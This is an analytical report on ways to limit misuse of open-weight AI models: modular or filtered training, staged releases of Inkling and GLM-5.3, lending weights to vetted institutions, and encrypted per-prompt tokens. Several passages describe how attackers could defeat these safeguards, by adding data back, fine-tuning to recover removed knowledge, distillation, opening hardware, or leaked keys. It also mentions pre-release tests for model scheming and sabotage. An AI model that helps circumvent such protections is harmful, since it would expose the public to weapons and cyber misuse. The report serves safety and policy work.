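OpenMined suggested, in its submission to the US government, using a model like DeepMind's RETRO, which looks up passages in a text database as it writes and so needs to store fewer facts in its weights. RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 with one twenty-fifth as many weights. A developer worried about biological weapons could publish such a model and leave biology out of the database, or keep the biology section in an enclave under shared control.

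RETRO's weights also encode information from its training text, so the developer would have to filter that text too. OpenMined counts it as an advantage that anyone can swap the database in minutes or hours on a single ordinary processor, but an attacker could do the same to add the missing biology papers.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM, which adds a small module of extra weights to every layer of the model for each risky subject. When the model trains on virology, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to make predictions, but the training mostly changes the module. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

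The researchers tested GRAM on a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the model resisted hostile fine-tuning about as strongly as filtered models did. One training run could replace five filtered models, and the four modules can be kept or deleted in sixteen combinations. A simpler method, adding removable adapters to a filtered model, did about as well in the main tests. But GRAM did better than both filtering and adapters when half of the training text had no topic labels. That is encouraging, because no company could label all its data correctly.

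With such a model, a developer could publish everything except the virology module and host the complete version for vetted biosecurity laboratories. Most researchers would work with the published weights, and the few who need the virology module would use it remotely. Of these designs, this one comes closest to giving researchers the access they want without also giving it to attackers.

The method is also at an early stage. The largest model tested had 5 billion weights, Anthropic has not used the method in its products, and the researchers still have to work out how to train such a model to follow instructions. It is also unclear how well the method would work on larger models. Roland and colleagues found that bigger models fell further behind an unfiltered model on the missing subject and recovered less of it through fine-tuning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*,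 bigger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to catch up. The two experiments measured different things, so neither answers the question. A very capable model might also infer some of the missing facts.

### Hosted access first, weights later

Thinking Machines, the American company led by Mira Murati, released the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). Two weeks later, the company explained in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) how it had decided that the release was safe.

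The company tested Inkling in three ways. Its own staff measured the model's knowledge of weapons and hacking, its ability to apply that knowledge, and its responses to harmful requests, including a set covering 17 languages. Four outside organisations then tested it before release: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Finally, the company fine-tuned the model to find out how much harm it could do at worst.

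Thinking Machines asked whether publishing Inkling's weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond existing open models, and whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangers easier to exploit. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. A clear yes to either question would presumably have stopped the release, but the company gave no figure for how much added risk would be too much, and says it will publish its stop conditions later. The decision was also fairly easy, since the company's own statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, says Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed".

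Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's weights were available at launch, and that only a lighter version, Inkling-Small, had to wait for further tests. Inkling therefore had no period of hosted public access before its weights were released. The staged release that Thinking Machines describes is mainly a plan for more dangerous models. Defenders would get hosted access early, vetted defenders could fine-tune the model, and vetted safety researchers would get white-box access. The public would then use the model under monitoring, and the company might release the weights after that.

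Hosted fine-tuning is the most unusual of these stages. Users supply their own data and training code, while the company keeps the weights and can watch for misuse or close an account. Thinking Machines says this captures most of the benefits of openness, though it has an interest in the claim because it sells such a service, called Tinker. Still, Tinker offers something that trials of remote execution on private models have lacked.

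GLM-5.3 is a better example of a staged release. Z.AI let selected security partners use the model during the two-week delay, then published the weights on 28 August. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

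A two-week delay is long enough to run tests but not to repair much software. At the launch, Z.AI listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, many of which volunteers maintain. The model card gives GLM-5.3's hacking scores but no results from the safety evaluation, so outsiders cannot use it to judge what the delay achieved. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. A criminal running a private copy would therefore not need a review. The model's page on Hugging Face later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 40 altered versions, mostly compressed ones.

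### One model moving through the stages

Z.AI and Concordia AI's framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish a green-zone model, but they should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model and suspend the release of a red-zone one. The framework sets a lower danger threshold for open weights than for hosted models, because the developer can't add protection after release. *Beyond the Binary* similarly proposes that developers open a model only when they have credible evidence that they or others can manage its risks.

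A made-up example shows what evidence each stage could require. Suppose a new model, with its refusals removed, builds working attacks for 45 of 100 known software flaws, while the best existing open model builds them for 20. The developer puts the new model in the yellow zone.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Private tests | Staff and outside testers | The model cannot attack a well-defended network by itself |
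| Early defence | Vetted security teams, on the developer's machines | Software makers have fixed most of the serious flaws the teams found |
| Deep study | Vetted researchers, who can read internals and fine-tune | Their attacks bring out little more ability than the private tests did |
| Public hosting | Anyone with an account, under monitoring | Serious misuse is rare, and the developer understands how it happens |
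| Open weights | Anyone | No later stage, because the developer cannot take the weights back |

The security teams find 800 serious flaws in two months, and software makers fix 700 of them, so the model moves to the next stage. Researchers then fine-tune it and raise its score from 45 to 60. The developer postpones the following stage while it studies why the private tests underestimated the danger. It later opens public hosting and sees little misuse. Six months after the first tests, a competitor publishes a model that scores 57. Attackers can now download a model that scores only 3 points lower, so the developer releases the weights.

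Public hosting provides weaker evidence than it seems to, because people behave differently when a company is monitoring them and its filters are on. The comparison with other open models is also flawed, because the competitor's release made this one acceptable and this one could do the same for the next. These small steps can add up, so the framework advises developers to review their combined effect periodically. *Beyond the Binary* notes that no common standard exists. Without one, a less careful company could have published the same model on the first day.

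### Lending weights to vetted institutions

Archives of medical and genetic records often share data with scientists who describe their study and whose institutions promise not to pass the records on. A developer could share model weights on the same terms. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists controlled download for approved users among the options for risky models.

If a developer gives a model's weights only to approved institutions, researchers keep most of the benefits of having a copy, though they can share altered models only with other approved institutions. Misuse becomes less likely because the developer knows who has the model, but the developer can't see what they do with it. It can demand that an institution delete its copy, but it can't verify that the institution has done so.

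The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of institutions given the weights. If each institution has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, ten institutions have about a 10% chance of at least one leak, and fifty have about a 39% chance. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked this way in 2023.

A developer could hide a different pattern in each copy of the weights it lends to researchers, which would let it trace a leak to its source. The risk of being identified might make borrowers more careful, but a skilled thief can remove the patterns, and tracing a leak does not undo it. This arrangement suits a model that is somewhat too risky to release to everyone but whose leak would not be a disaster.

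### Encrypted weights on users' own machines

Some researchers want to publish weights that work only with permission. In one design, the weights stay encrypted until an approved GPU decrypts them, but nobody has yet demonstrated this for a frontier model. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming "Open AI"*, propose a more general scheme, in which a model is "open-access, monetizable, and loyal". Anyone may download the model and run it, but each prompt needs its own token from the owner:

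1. The user writes a prompt, x, and the software turns it into a short code, h(x), such as a hash.
2. The user sends the code to the owner, who checks whether to allow the use.
3. The owner combines the code with a secret key, k, to make a token, p = σ(h(x), k), and sends it back.
4. The user's copy of the model processes x and p together. With a valid token, the answer is close to what the original model would give. Without one, the answer is useless.

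A token for "How do I bake bread?" would not work for "How do I build a bomb?", because the two questions have different hashes. "Monetizable" means that the owner can charge for every use, and "loyal" means that the model does not work properly unless the owner approved the use beforehand.

The scheme protects privacy but makes the model somewhat less safe. A hash reveals nothing about the prompt, so the owner could charge for the bomb question without recognising it. Cheng and colleagues also allow the code to contain identifying features of the prompt. These could let the owner screen for dangerous requests, but would reveal more of what the user wrote. A developer worried about misuse would want the features, even though an evaluator with secret test questions would prefer the hash.

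Researchers would gain less than the word "open" suggests. Cheng and colleagues compare the published model to a compiled program, which people can run without seeing how it works. Researchers who study internal mechanisms need the details that this format has to hide. Fine-tuning requires the owner's approval, and a test with 10,000 prompts requires 10,000 tokens. If the owner goes out of business, the researcher's copy stops giving useful answers, much like a hosted model that its developer has retired.

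The protection must also hold against an attacker who can inspect the whole file and buy as many tokens as they can afford. Such an attacker should still be unable to build an ordinary model that does the same work without tokens. This is hard to achieve, because distillation needs only a large number of answers. If the protection depends on hardware, the attacker also owns the machine and can open it, and today's enclaves are weakest against someone with that kind of physical access.

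A single leak does different damage under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What leaks | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered or modular open model | An unfiltered version or a withheld module | The missing knowledge becomes public, but only if the developer had kept it |
| Staged release | The hosted weights | The last stage begins early, before defenders are ready |
| Weights lent to institutions | One institution's copy | Anyone can have the model, and the agreements bind only the borrowers |
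| Encrypted weights | The decrypted weights from one machine | Anyone can run the model without permission, and the encryption on other copies no longer matters |
| Encrypted weights | The owner's secret key | Attackers can approve their own prompts |

The owner can't change a copy of the model after publishing it. Cheng and colleagues present this as a benefit, because users can then trust that the copy stays the same. But it also meant that the owner could not repair the broken lock in the last case by updating the model.

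### Objections from both sides

Supporters of open models can object that tiered access is still closed access. OpenMined expects this objection to its own scheme for shared control, and replies that openness depends on who takes part in the decisions. It concedes that a model would still be closed if a company shared control with only one other party.

By that standard, the objection is right about some schemes. Toh and Jain propose an open tier for learning, a middle tier with checks that tighten as models become more capable, and a frontier tier whose weights the public can never download. Even with independent bodies assigning the tiers, researchers would need permission to study the strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise require organisations to register for their models that are best at hacking, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these lasting limits with Z.AI's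 temporary ones. Z.AI named a rough date and kept to it, so the objection hardly applies to GLM-5.3. It applies more to Thinking Machines' plan, at least until the company publishes the evidence that would justify moving a model from one stage to the next.

Critics of open release object that a staged release still ends with weights that nobody can recall. Thinking Machines answers that a developer can stop at any stage. But no schedule can satisfy both these critics and supporters of open access, because a developer that keeps the option to stop can be accused of keeping access closed, and promising to publish the weights eventually means giving up that option.

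Delaying release gives defenders time, which helps more against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, but it can't reveal methods of attack not yet invented. Hossain and colleagues note that researchers have already had to overturn conclusions about tamper resistance. A developer planning to publish a model therefore has the most to gain from removing dangerous knowledge beforehand, because the next method of breaking refusals would then expose less.
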